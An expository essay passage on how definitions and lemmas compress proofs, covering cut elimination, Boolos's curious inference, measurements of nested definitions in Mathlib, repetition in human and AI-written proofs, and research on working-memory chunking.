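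Each of these properties mentions the previous one twice, so writing out the definitions in full doubles the length at every level. But as Buss notes, the rewriting trick of Ferrante and Rackoff keeps the formulas short even without names. Nearly all of the huge saving therefore comes from proving facts about *every* y rather than from having a word for "good".

General lemmas shorten proofs much less in propositional logic, which has no "for all". Suppose we add a rule that lets us substitute other formulas for the variables in a proved formula. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* notes that the resulting system is polynomially equivalent to extended Frege, which allows abbreviations, so general lemmas of this kind shorten proofs about as much as abbreviations do.

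### Removing lemmas from a proof

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in *first-order logic*, where "for all" and "there exists" range over objects but not over sets or properties of objects. In his system, the rule for using a lemma is called *cut*, and it lets us conclude C if we can prove A and can prove C with the help of A. His *cut elimination* theorem shows how to turn any proof that uses this rule into one that doesn't.

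The method replaces a lemma about a complicated statement with lemmas about its parts, and repeats this until no lemmas are left. When a proof uses a general lemma for x = 5 and x = 8, the method copies the lemma's proof once for each number. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, explains that every formula in the finished proof is part of the statement being proved, except that particular objects may replace its variables. So a proof without cuts from our two premises about P can't introduce a notion like "good".

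Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in the late 1970s how much longer a proof can become when its lemmas are removed. In the worst case, the growth exceeds any fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2ⁿ)). *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula that has a proof of at most 253 lines when cuts, or uses of lemmas, are allowed. Proving it by resolution, a method common in theorem-proving programs, takes at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses.

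Buss shows that the height of the stack depends on the *depth* of the lemmas, which is how deeply their statements nest "for all", "if … then" and the like. Removing lemmas of depth d requires at most a stack of d + 1 twos with the height of the original proof on top, and some proofs need a stack nearly d twos high. A few deeply nested lemmas can therefore shorten a proof far more than a long list of simple ones.

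These are worst cases, and Pudlak writes that the known lower bounds on proof length concern artificial statements or very weak systems. Many lemmas save no steps. By Aryal's count, a lemma with a proof of p steps that is used u times saves (u − 1)p steps but adds about u + 1 steps for stating and citing it. A lemma used only once therefore makes a proof slightly longer, though it may make the proof easier to follow. Aryal finds that most of the intermediate claims within Mathlib's proofs are used only once.

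The philosopher George Boolos nevertheless thought the extreme cases mattered. As Aryal recounts, Boolos's *Don't eliminate cut* (1984) gave an inference that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas but has no cut-free proof that anyone could write down. On this view, lemmas can always be eliminated in principle, but not always in practice.

### Boolos's curious inference

Three years later, Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, described a case in which even lemmas don't help enough. It has five premises, which hold for all n and x:

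1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. D(1)
5. D(x) implies D(x + 1)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

The function f grows extremely fast. The premises give f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a stack of x twos. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The conclusion clearly follows, because D holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and f(5, 5) is one of those numbers.

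According to *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025), Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. The system, from Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*, allows lemmas. But each new property in the previous example added only one two to the stack, and 65,536 twos would not be nearly enough here.

*Second-order logic* also lets people say "for every set". Its *comprehension* principle guarantees that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Boolos used this to give a proof that takes a page or two, and Ketland sets out a version in fourteen lemmas, which the proof checker Isabelle verifies quickly:

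- Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.
- If x is in N, so is f(1, x). This is true for x = 1, since f(1, 1) = 2, and increasing x by 1 only adds 2 to the result. The values of x for which it is true therefore form an inductive set, which must contain all of N.
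- Suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the same is true for n + 1. We have f(n + 1, 1) = 2, and if f(n + 1, x) is in N, then f(n + 1, x + 1) is too, because it equals f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
- The values of n with this property therefore form an inductive set, which contains 5. Since 5 is also in N, so is f(5, 5).
- By premises 4 and 5, the things that satisfy D form an inductive set. That set contains all of N, including f(5, 5).

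The proof never calculates f(5, 5).

The second-order proof is shorter because it treats all the values of n that meet a complicated condition as a set, then applies a general fact about sets to it. Sets are needed only to make the proof short, since the conclusion already follows from the premises in first-order logic. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports that the second-order proof fills less than a page even with no abbreviations, so abbreviations don't explain why it is shorter.

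Someone could also give much the same short proof in first-order logic by adding the axioms of ZFC, a first-order theory, to Boolos's premises. The inference shows that richer concepts can make a proof feasible, but those concepts bring extra assumptions about which sets exist. Ketland argues that *nominalists*, philosophers who deny that numbers or sets exist, can't explain how anyone knows that the inference is valid, since the only feasible proofs rely on such objects.

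Kurt Gödel had noticed the general phenomenon in 1936, when he found that letting arithmetic refer to sets one level higher shortens infinitely many proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. Ketland points out that this kind of shortening is possible even when the stronger theory proves nothing new about numbers. For example, ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order theory of whole numbers. Every statement of arithmetic provable in ACA₀ is also provable in Peano arithmetic, but sometimes only with a vastly longer proof. In this respect ACA₀ is like an explicit definition, except that replacing a word with a formula isn't enough to remove its sets.

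Boolos also argued that, because people easily recognise that his inference is valid, no standard first-order system is a satisfactory idealisation of how they do it. This is a strong argument against the idea that people work through a first-order derivation from the five premises alone. But it doesn't show that they think in second-order logic, because someone who already accepted a first-order theory of sets could follow the same short proof.

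Ketland gives more ordinary examples. If 100 people each live in exactly one of the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. First-order logic can express this without numbers by saying that there are people x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all different. Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation in that form would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Yet the non-mathematicians he asked found similar inferences obvious, such as that 20 people with only 15 handouts will have to share.

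## Nested definitions measured in a library of formal mathematics

Logicians designed Boolos's inference and the towers of exponentials to be extreme, so how much ordinary mathematics gains from its names and lemmas has to be measured. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) combine a simple model of naming with measurements of Mathlib. They argue that nested definitions and theorems can make the mathematics people discover and value short, and that this distinguishes it from the rest of what follows from the axioms.

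### Names for numbers

Someone whose only symbol is a stroke for 1 needs 999 strokes to write 999. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, nine of each symbol are enough, which makes 27. Ancient Egyptian scribes wrote numbers this way. (Modern notation needs only three digits because it also has signs for 2 to 9 and uses position to show which power of ten each digit multiplies.)

No number below 1,000 needs more than 27 symbols, and none below 10,000 needs more than 36. Each new name, together with nine more symbols, multiplies the range by ten, so the range grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Other sets of names give different results:

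| Names kept, besides 1 | Names up to 999 | Symbols needed for 999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 999 |
| Powers of ten | 2 | 27 |
| Powers of two | 9 | 8 |
| Squares | 30 | 4 |
| Every number | 998 | 1 |

Naming the squares keeps expressions short because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. But covering the numbers below a million takes 998 squares, compared with 19 powers of two or five powers of ten. More names make expressions shorter but take up more long-term storage. Aksenov and colleagues favour sparse sets such as the powers of ten, whose range grows exponentially with the number of names.

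The names shorten the expressions for some numbers more than others. In an example from *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which borrows the model, the powers of three have names, so 27 takes one symbol but 25 takes five: two nines, two threes and a one.

### When order matters

The terms of a sum can be added in any order, but the steps of a proof usually can't be rearranged freely. Using the letters a and b, there are 2,047 strings of at most ten letters if order matters, but only 66 if it doesn't, because a string is then determined by how many of each letter it contains.

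Adding names does little to offset this growth. Suppose a reasoner has names for 1,022 strings, which together with a and b makes 1,024 symbols. There are 1,024ˢ, or 2¹⁰ˢ, ways to write s symbols in a row, and there are 2ʳ strings of r letters. So for any length r, some strings still need about r/10 symbols, and the thousand or so names can shorten those strings by a factor of about ten at most.

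Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names for strings of each length is at most some fixed power of that length, the range still grows only in proportion to the number of symbols. For example, a million strings of 1,000 letters might have names, but there are about 10³⁰¹ such strings, so a random one almost certainly has no name. The paper also proves that a much larger set of names makes the range grow faster. In that set, roughly a fifth of all strings of 100 letters have names, which is more than 10²⁹ names.

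Whether a sparse set of names works well depends on how fast the number of possibilities grows. The paper describes systems in which order matters but the number of different results grows only as a power of the length. A sparse set of names works about as well in those systems as it does for numbers.

### Human mathematics as the part that compresses

The number of provable statements grows extremely fast. Barkeshli and colleagues, including Michael Freedman, who also co-wrote the Mathlib study, give a deliberately silly example in their essay. They join every pair of theorems with "and", then do the same with the results. Ten theorems give about 100 after one round, 10,000 after two, and about 10¹⁶ after four, almost all of them worthless.

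Aksenov and colleagues propose that human mathematics grows more like the whole numbers. On this view, the number of results up to a given length grows only as a power of that length, so a sparse set of names can cover them. This claim is stronger than saying that human mathematics is a tiny fraction of what is provable, which could be true even if both grew exponentially.

They also argue that most provable statements resist compression. Their example is the statement that a given formula of propositional logic is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. For a typical formula, they expect every proof to be about as long as a check of all the assignments, and 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. They say that much shorter proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But P ≠ NP doesn't rule out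 short proofs, because they might exist and be hard to find. Ruling them out requires the stronger assumption NP ≠ coNP, and even that implies only that some of these formulas have no short proof, which may not include the typical ones.

The proposal bears on premise 3, that a thing's behaviour has a short description. One explanation for why this is so often true in mathematics was that mathematicians only name functions they can describe briefly. Aksenov and colleagues extend this explanation to whole theories, proposing that people work in areas where definitions help. Barkeshli and colleagues add that chance probably shaped the course of mathematics, as it did evolution. If so, other reasoners might arrive at different definitions.

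Aksenov and colleagues suggest that compression could help measure how interesting a theorem is, with high scores for short statements that need long proofs. They also give a counterexample, the statement "This system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols." It is short even for some enormous values of k, but Pudlak showed that its proofs within the system have length at least roughly √k. Such statements would score very highly, yet few people would find each one interesting.

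### How the study measured Mathlib

The study used the version of Mathlib from 17 October 2025. Its network has 463,719 elements, including Mathlib's definitions, lemmas and theorems and basic items from Lean's core library, such as "and" and the natural numbers. For each element, a program counted how often its statement and proof refer to every other element. About 60 pairs of elements refer to each other, and merging each pair left 463,661 elements and no loops.

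The core items are the primitives, each with an unwrapped length of 1. An example of a longer item is the lemma that if A and B are both true, then B is true. In Lean's internal form, it refers four times to a basic type, twice to "and", and once to the rule for extracting the second half of an "and", so its unwrapped length is 7. A theorem that referred to this lemma three times and to "and" twice would have an unwrapped length of 3 × 7 + 2 = 23. The calculation only multiplies and adds counts, so it works even when the unwrapped expression would be too long for anyone to write out.

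The study measured wrapped length as the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the Lean source code for an element. An element's *depth* is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to a primitive, so the lemma has depth 1 and the theorem has depth 2.

### What the study found

Median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth. Depth reaches about 300, and the longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. That is about 345 doublings, a little more than one per level.

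Median wrapped length barely changes with depth, staying between roughly 50 and 120 tokens apart from some outliers at the greatest depths. A new element built on 200 layers of earlier work therefore takes about as much writing as one built on 20.

Elements with more tokens also tend to have greater unwrapped lengths, with the median growing about 16-fold for every ten extra tokens. Some very short elements still have very large unwrapped lengths because they restate or specialise something much deeper. One has seven tokens and expands to about 10⁴⁸ primitives.

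Names for powers of ten follow a similar pattern. A thousand is ten hundreds, and ten thousand is ten thousands, so each definition takes ten symbols and each level multiplies the unwrapped length by ten. Every name in this model has the same wrapped length, so the model doesn't explain why elements with more tokens tend to expand further. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes elements that work like these names with others that work like 999, an ordinary number written using the names.

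They haven't identified which elements are the names, and they call this a central problem. When they counted only elements resembling definitions as names, they found little compression. This fits the earlier examples from logic, where general lemmas could shorten proofs far more than abbreviations could.

### Do the measurements favour the model?

Aksenov and colleagues conclude that Mathlib fits the model in which order doesn't matter and conflicts with the versions they studied in which it does. In their model of ordered strings with few names, almost no name is useful in defining another, so definitions don't nest. But this assumes that the names are like random strings. Well-chosen names can nest perfectly well when order matters:

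- P₁ = ab and Q₁ = ba
- P₂ = P₁Q₁ = abba and Q₂ = Q₁P₁ = baab
- P₃ = P₂Q₂ = abbabaab and Q₃ = Q₂P₂ = baababba

Each definition is two symbols long and each level doubles the unwrapped length, so unwrapped length grows exponentially with depth while wrapped length stays flat, as in Mathlib. The only two names at each level greatly shorten the strings built from them but can't shorten most strings.

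The measurements are therefore good evidence that mathematicians nest their definitions, but they can't show whether order matters in mathematics, because the network records how often one element refers to another but not in what order. Two proofs that use the same lemmas equally often but arrange them differently look identical in the network.

The measurements also give little support to the claim about growth. Fewer than half a million elements are spread over lengths of up to 10¹⁰⁴, and any library that people could write would be just as sparse on that scale. Testing the claim would require an estimate of how many worthwhile results exist at each length, including those not in Mathlib.

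### Most of the unwrapped length is repetition

Unwrapped length counts a lemma again every time something refers to it, as if each proof were a tree with no shared parts. The theorem with 10¹⁰⁴ primitives depends on fewer than half a million different elements, since that is all the network contains. Someone checking everything behind the theorem would need to read each one only once.

Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, separate repetition from other kinds of saving in Metamath's main library. They looked at the first 60 per cent of the library, which contains 27,233 theorems and about 1.8 million steps in total. When fully expanded, the median proof alone has about 3 × 10⁵⁴ steps.

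For 17 of the simpler theorems, they compared several ways of storing the proofs:

| How the proofs are stored | Total size |
|---|---|
| Fully expanded | 5 × 10²² |
| Each identical part stored once | 21,472 |
| Compressed by a program, starting from the expanded proofs | 3,017 |
| As people wrote them | 2,302 |
| Human version, compressed further by a program | 1,831 |

Storing repeated parts only once shrinks the proofs by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸. Human-written lemmas shrink them by only a further factor of nine. These lemmas can have gaps that can be filled differently each time, so one lemma can replace parts that are similar but not identical. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) gives one example, a theorem that no natural number has 0 as its successor. Its proof has 2.53 × 10²² steps when expanded and 3,647 when repeated parts are stored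 only once.

Premise 1 concerns what a reasoner can hold in mind, so the relevant size counts each shared part only once. A reasoner doesn't have to think through the same lemma again every time it is used. Even a few thousand steps are far too many to keep in mind at once, so the premise doesn't need a number like 10¹⁰⁴.

### How Lean and its users shape the numbers

The two lengths also start from different texts, wrapped length from the source file and unwrapped length from the internal version that Lean produces. A *tactic*, a command that makes Lean write part of a proof automatically, may be one token in the file and hundreds of references in the internal version. Counting references would have made some elements look long only because they use tactics, which is partly why Aksenov and colleagues counted tokens instead. But as a result, some of the apparent compression comes from automation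 rather than from mathematical definitions.

Li and colleagues estimate that Lean inserts 74.2 per cent of the dependencies in Mathlib. When someone writes a + 0 = a, for instance, Lean adds references that specify what "+" and "0" mean for that kind of number. The second most cited element in the library, with 69,580 citations, is just the rule that everything equals itself. Lean also automatically generates addition versions of many theorems about multiplication, where a textbook author would just write "similarly".

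Depth also depends on how researchers build the network. Li and colleagues used a different extraction method and a February 2026 version of Mathlib, and obtained 308,129 elements and a depth of 84 instead of about 300. Doubling at every level therefore describes one network, and another network of the same mathematics could give a different rate.

### Repetition in human and AI-written proofs

Aksenov and colleagues measured how far proofs expand, but not how well the proofs' authors avoid repetition. Aryal tested this by using cut elimination to remove all the intermediate claims from each proof. A program then looked for repeated parts and named those worth naming. Aryal compared how much this shortened the proof with how much the author's own intermediate claims had shortened it, ignoring any claims that made it longer.

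The proofs came from Mathlib, two human research projects and several AI-written collections. The largest of these was a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Another was a proof about packing spheres by Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc. The first two columns below convert Aryal's averages into percentages:

| Proofs | Reduction available | Reduction achieved | Share achieved | Share achieved in proofs without automation |
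|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.7% | 2.0% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 7.0% | 4.3% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 7.7% | 2.4% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (Gauss) | 10.6% | 1.5% | 14% | 33% |

The figure was 30 per cent for AI-written solutions to Putnam competition problems and 33 per cent for AI-written solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though the Olympiad figure comes from only 29 proofs.

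OpenAI's proofs benefit slightly more from their intermediate claims than Mathlib's do, but they contain much more repetition and many claims that don't help. Including the intermediate claims makes 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 26 per cent of proofs in the human research projects and 13 per cent in Mathlib.

Part of the gap comes from automation. Tactics often write highly repetitive proofs, and an author can't name a part inside a tactic's output. This happens in Mathlib too. Its proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, a table of numbers, has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps, and naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052. In proofs that don't use such automation, the human research projects do almost as well as Mathlib, while OpenAI's proofs still do worse. Mathlib also benefits from reviewers who ask for shorter proofs before accepting them.

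Aryal's measure detects only identical parts within one proof, so it misses general lemmas that people use in many cases. When Aryal treated each project's own lemmas as intermediate claims, the difference between OpenAI's projects and Mathlib's was not statistically significant. The figures are evidence that AI systems leave more repetition in their proofs, but not that they are worse at finding useful abstractions.

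### When a name pays for itself

Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, give a formula for how much a name saves. If a part of a proof has b symbols and occurs r times, naming it saves

(r − 1)(b − 1) − 2

symbols. For a 20-symbol part that occurs ten times, the original takes 200 symbols. With a name, the ten references take ten symbols, the definition takes another 20, and one more marks the start of the definition. The total is 31, so the name saves 169 symbols, as the formula gives: 9 × 19 − 2 = 169.

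Naming a part that occurs twice saves nothing unless the part has at least four symbols, and a two-symbol part must occur at least four times. The same formula underlies Aryal's test for whether an intermediate claim is worthwhile. The formula applies to parts that are identical every time. If a lemma has gaps to fill, each use must also specify what fills them, which reduces the saving.

How many symbols a name saves depends on which other names exist. Suppose the 20-symbol part contains a ten-symbol part that occurs nowhere else. The smaller part occurs ten times at first, so naming it would save 9 × 9 − 2 = 79 symbols. Once the larger part has a name, the smaller one occurs only once, inside the definition, and naming it adds two symbols. Gromov and Evdokimov's program therefore recalculates the savings after adding each name. It stops when no remaining name would save symbols, although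 this doesn't guarantee the shortest possible result.

By the formula, naming something that occurs only once always adds two symbols. Yet Wernhard and Zombori found that 20 per cent of the theorems in their part of Metamath's library have only one citation, and that 12 per cent make the library longer even though other proofs cite them. The extra length can be worthwhile. If someone divides a 200-step argument into ten 20-step lemmas and uses each once, the total grows by 20 symbols, but a reader can check the argument 20 steps at a time.

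For someone with limited working memory, the size of each piece may matter more than the total length. This makes the flat wrapped length in Mathlib more relevant to Ruthenis's argument than the enormous unwrapped lengths, because the text someone has to write or read for an element can stay about the same size while the mathematics behind it grows.

Barkeshli and colleagues point out another drawback of adding names. Each new lemma shortens some proofs but gives a reasoner more options to consider at every step. Gromov and Evdokimov's experiments suggest how the two effects can cancel out. They gave a theorem-generating program libraries of different sizes and counted how many of 963 theorems from Metamath it covered. A library of about 1,280 lemmas covered 44 at the start, compared with 29 for a library of 675. After another minute of computing, each had added an average of about 1.6 theorems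 that none of the libraries had covered at first.

### Naming is not forgetting

By the end of Ruthenis's four steps, the reasoner has set the low-level description aside. Mathlib, by contrast, keeps every definition and proof, so its names are abbreviations that anyone can expand. Aksenov and colleagues' network would be the same whether a contributor who cites a theorem knows its proof by heart or has never read it.

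Mathlib does let people use a theorem or definition without knowing what is inside it. Li and colleagues found that 43.9 per cent of dependencies occur only in proofs, so a person can understand and cite a theorem's statement without looking at those dependencies. A typical file uses 1.6 per cent of the elements its imports make available. But Lean sometimes has to expand a definition to check a later proof, and a contributor whose proof fails for this reason may have to look inside the definition too. To find out how often contributors forget what is inside, researchers would have to test them, for example by asking them to reconstruct the proofs of theorems they have recently cited.

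## Working memory, chunks and learned libraries

Ruthenis claims that summaries free up working memory. Psychologists have measured its capacity, though mostly with digits, words and shapes rather than theorems.

### Seven items, or four

In the usual test, an experimenter reads out a list at about one item per second and the listener repeats it in order. The listener's *memory span* is the list length they get right half the time, which is about seven for digits.

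In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) asked whether this limit applies to the amount of information or to the number of items. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people would remember only two or three such words. In an experiment he describes, people remembered about five of these words, or 50 bits, and about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of *chunks*, units that memory treats as one, and depends very little on how much information each contains.

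People can therefore remember more by building bigger chunks. Most people can't repeat the binary digits 101000100111001110. Split into threes, they become 101 000 100 111 001 110, and replacing each triple with its value gives 504716. Sidney Smith taught schemes like this to 20 people, whose spans were nine for binary digits and seven for the digits 0 to 7. With groups of three, a span of seven should let them repeat 21 binary digits, but after five or ten minutes of study people gained less than their spans predicted. Miller thought they were losing part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

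Ordinary span tests let people rehearse and group the items, which inflates the result. Nelson Cowan's lower estimate of about four chunks comes from experiments that limit rehearsal and grouping. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) describes one in which people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the list contained single words or pairs of words they had already learned. A learned pair therefore took up no more room than one word.

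The number also varies with the material, so four is a convenient round figure. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes.

Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan also tested whether people can form chunks on the spot. Their 61 participants always saw three items of one kind first, such as three colours, and then items of other kinds after a pause.

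| What followed the first three items | Total items | Recalled from the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.60 |
| One item | 4 | 2.44 |
| Three items of one kind | 6 | 2.24 |
| Three items of different kinds, with pauses between them | 6 | 2.08 |
| Three sets of three | 12 | 1.54 |

Grouping helped slightly, as the difference between the two six-item conditions shows, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenters removed the pauses. Even with the pauses, each set had not become a single chunk, because adding three items of one kind did more harm than adding one. Similarly, a student who has just read the definition of a limit probably still has to keep track of its separate parts.

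### From seven digits to 79

Chess masters have had years to form their chunks. After looking at a position from a game for five to ten seconds, a master can reproduce nearly all of it, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe a 1973 experiment in which William Chase and Herbert Simon placed the pieces at random, and players of every skill level did badly. Masters therefore do better on real positions because they recognise patterns they have often seen, not because they have better memories in general. Chase and Simon also found that masters and novices differed much less in how many patterns they recalled than in how many pieces.

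But masters often recalled more patterns than short-term memory should be able to hold. Neil Charness later found that tasks known to disrupt short-term memory didn't impair recall of the patterns, which suggests that masters stored them elsewhere.

The clearest evidence of where chunks come from is a study of one man, SF. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised his digit span from 7 to 79. For the first four days he rehearsed the digits, reached eight or nine, and said that was his limit. On the fifth day he passed ten. SF was a good long-distance runner, and had begun to hear the digits as running times. For example, he took 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added years and ages, so 896 became a man aged 89.6.

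Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation while SF was still using only running times and easy number patterns. His span fell by about 20 per cent when they read him digits that fitted neither, and rose by more than 25 per cent when every group could be a running time.

His working memory doesn't seem to have grown. Practice with digits did not increase his span for letters. He never put more than four digits in a coded group, or more than four groups in a cluster. When he had to recite the alphabet at speed for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot only the last few digits. After one hour-long session, he was given another hour to recall the groups he had heard, and he recalled all but one. The digits were in long-term memory, and Chase and Ericsson put the reliable capacity of short-term memory at three or four units, with or without practice.

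SF also needed to recall the groups in the right order, so he arranged them in a hierarchy, with groups in clusters and clusters in larger clusters. Another trainee turned digits into dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m., but she built no hierarchy and tried to hold all the dates in short-term memory. She never remembered more than four of them, or about 18 digits.

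The method doesn't depend on running. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* (1987) reports that two people with average spans learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns and imagining these along a familiar route.

These results support premise 1, that a limited reasoner can't hold full low-level descriptions in mind, but they complicate it. Working memory holds three or four units, far too few for the hundred or so definitions behind cosine. Yet SF kept 79 digits available with a working memory of ordinary size, so length alone doesn't put a description out of reach. The skill took him hundreds of hours to learn, though, and retrieval was slow. When the experimenters read him a group from a list and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if the two groups were in the same cluster and 10.1 if they weren't.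 Someone who had memorised the whole construction of cosine this way could recite it, but would calculate with it very slowly.

### Recall follows description length

SF's running times came from his own past, so it is hard to predict how well a given list will compress. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played sequences of two tones, A and B, which are simple enough to calculate this. They described each sequence in a small language with two instructions, "stay on the same tone" and "change tone". The language can repeat any instruction or group of instructions, including groups that already contain repeats. A sequence's complexity is the length of its shortest description, where each instruction and each digit in the number of repeats adds to the length.

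Participants heard a sequence over and over, then had to respond whenever one of its tones was wrong. The researchers combined speed and errors into a single score in milliseconds, and estimated how much one unit of complexity added to it:

| Tones in the sequence | Sequences tested | Added by each unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 52.2 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 24.2 ms |
| 8 | 35 | 10.8 ms |
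| 6 | 31 | 1.4 ms |

For sequences of six tones, the correlation between complexity and performance was indistinguishable from zero. This figure leaves out AAAAAA, which requires no learning of a pattern. Six tones fit into memory as they are, so there is little reason to compress them. Compression matters more for longer sequences. With 16 tones, the correlation was 0.98, and people caught only 41 per cent of the wrong tones at the highest level of complexity.

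The number of runs of identical tones can't explain this. Eight As followed by eight Bs make two runs, and ABABABABABABABAB makes sixteen, but the two sequences have equally short descriptions and people did about equally well on both. Learning which tone usually follows which can't fully explain it either. The results in the table control for that learning, and in the 16-tone experiment it explained almost nothing once complexity was in the model.

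However, people don't always find the shortest description. The shortest one for ABBAAB treats it as AB, BA, AB, which breaks up the pairs BB and AA. Planton and colleagues predicted performance better when they allowed only descriptions that keep such runs whole, even though these are often longer. These predictions were also better than those from six earlier measures of complexity.

The correlation of 0.98 comes from ten sequences that the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that other long sequences might favour a different measure. The eight-tone experiment, where the correlation was about 0.6, is less open to this objection because it used every suitable sequence with equal numbers of As and Bs. A follow-up study, *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023), looked for signs of the same compression in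 the brain.

### Choosing helpers for later tasks

A listener remembering tones only has to compress what has already happened, but someone building up a stock of concepts also has to guess which ones will be useful later. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues studied this in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), using a series of puzzles in which participants had to copy patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants started with six simple pictures, such as a diagonal line, and seven operations, such as reflecting a picture or adding two together. They could save anything they made along the way as a *helper* to use in later puzzles.

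Programs that learn libraries of reusable helpers usually score a helper by multiplying its size by the number of past solutions that contain it. Suppose the first solution has nine parts, four of which form a cross. The whole solution scores 9 and the cross scores 4. If the next three solutions contain the cross but not the whole first solution, the cross's score rises to 16 while the first solution's stays at 9.

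The researchers recruited 30 people for each of two experiments. In the first, each of 14 patterns extended an earlier pattern, so saving past solutions worked well. In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. Each group combined a hidden shape with other pictures in the same four ways, and the researchers chose the patterns so that building one from another in its group was never a shortcut. It made sense to save the hidden shape instead, although it was never itself a puzzle in the group.

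They compared people with six models:

- one that saved nothing
- one that saved whatever best compressed the solutions so far
- one that saved every finished solution
- one that saved intermediate steps at random
- two that asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to write the solutions, with or without a record of earlier puzzles.

The model that saved nothing, the one that saved finished solutions and the one that saved random steps each got stuck in at least one experiment. In the experiment with hidden shapes, people's most popular helpers compressed the full series of puzzles better than the helpers of the three remaining models, and almost as well as helpers chosen with hindsight.

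Helpers also cut the average number of steps people needed per puzzle from about nine to about four. With helpers, the number of steps hardly changed as the puzzles grew more complicated, much as the wrapped length of new Mathlib entries stays flat as depth increases.

It is less certain that people were predicting future puzzles. Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a model that predicts them, so the evidence is that the other models did worse. They also pooled the participants and took the helpers that most people had saved. Pooling removes individual mistakes, so the resulting library may be better than a typical participant's. People may also simply like saving tidy, medium-sized shapes, which happened to be the useful ones here. The language model was meant to stand in for such preferences, but it may not share them.

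### Does a chunk hide its parts?

SF's running times were useful because he could turn them back into digits. Likewise, a master who remembers a chess pattern has to put every piece on its square, and a listener who has compressed 16 tones has to know what each one should be. Chunks like these work as abbreviations. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe working memory as holding *pointers*, which have no content themselves but indicate where to find it in long-term memory. A chunk of three items may need only one pointer while it is held in working memory, and three when the person unpacks it.

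Unpacking a chunk requires more than its label, because a label such as "near the world record for the mile" fits several times and so doesn't determine the last digit. When the experimenters showed SF groups from that day's session with the last digit missing, he could supply it 67 per cent of the time after four months of practice, and almost always after 250 hours.

A theorem can instead work as a black box. Someone who has forgotten the proof of Fermat's little theorem can still use it to find the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 7. Recall experiments can't measure this kind of saving, because they count forgetting the contents as failure.

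In an experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, Ben Shneiderman asked programmers to memorise short programs. The most experienced recalled 18 lines of a working program but only six of a scrambled one. Some of their mistakes, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurred or swapping lines whose order didn't matter, changed the text but not what the program did. So the programmers had partly remembered the program's behaviour and rebuilt the text from that.

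What people remember can also depend on what they expect to do with it. Go and gomoku use the same board and stones, but go players try to surround the opponent's stones, while gomoku players try to place five in a row. Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev taught people both games and showed them the same position twice, rotating it and swapping the colours the second time so that nobody would notice. When people thought the position came from go, they recalled the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it came from gomoku, the advantage reversed. This is consistent with people storing a lossy summary chosen to suit the questions they expect.

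The helpers in the grid puzzles are the nearest thing to black boxes. Each appears on the screen only as a finished picture, and the program stores a picture once even if someone builds it in two ways. But a helper takes no inputs, so it is an object rather than a function. Helpers also stay on the screen, so the experiment measures how people choose them rather than how much people can keep in mind.

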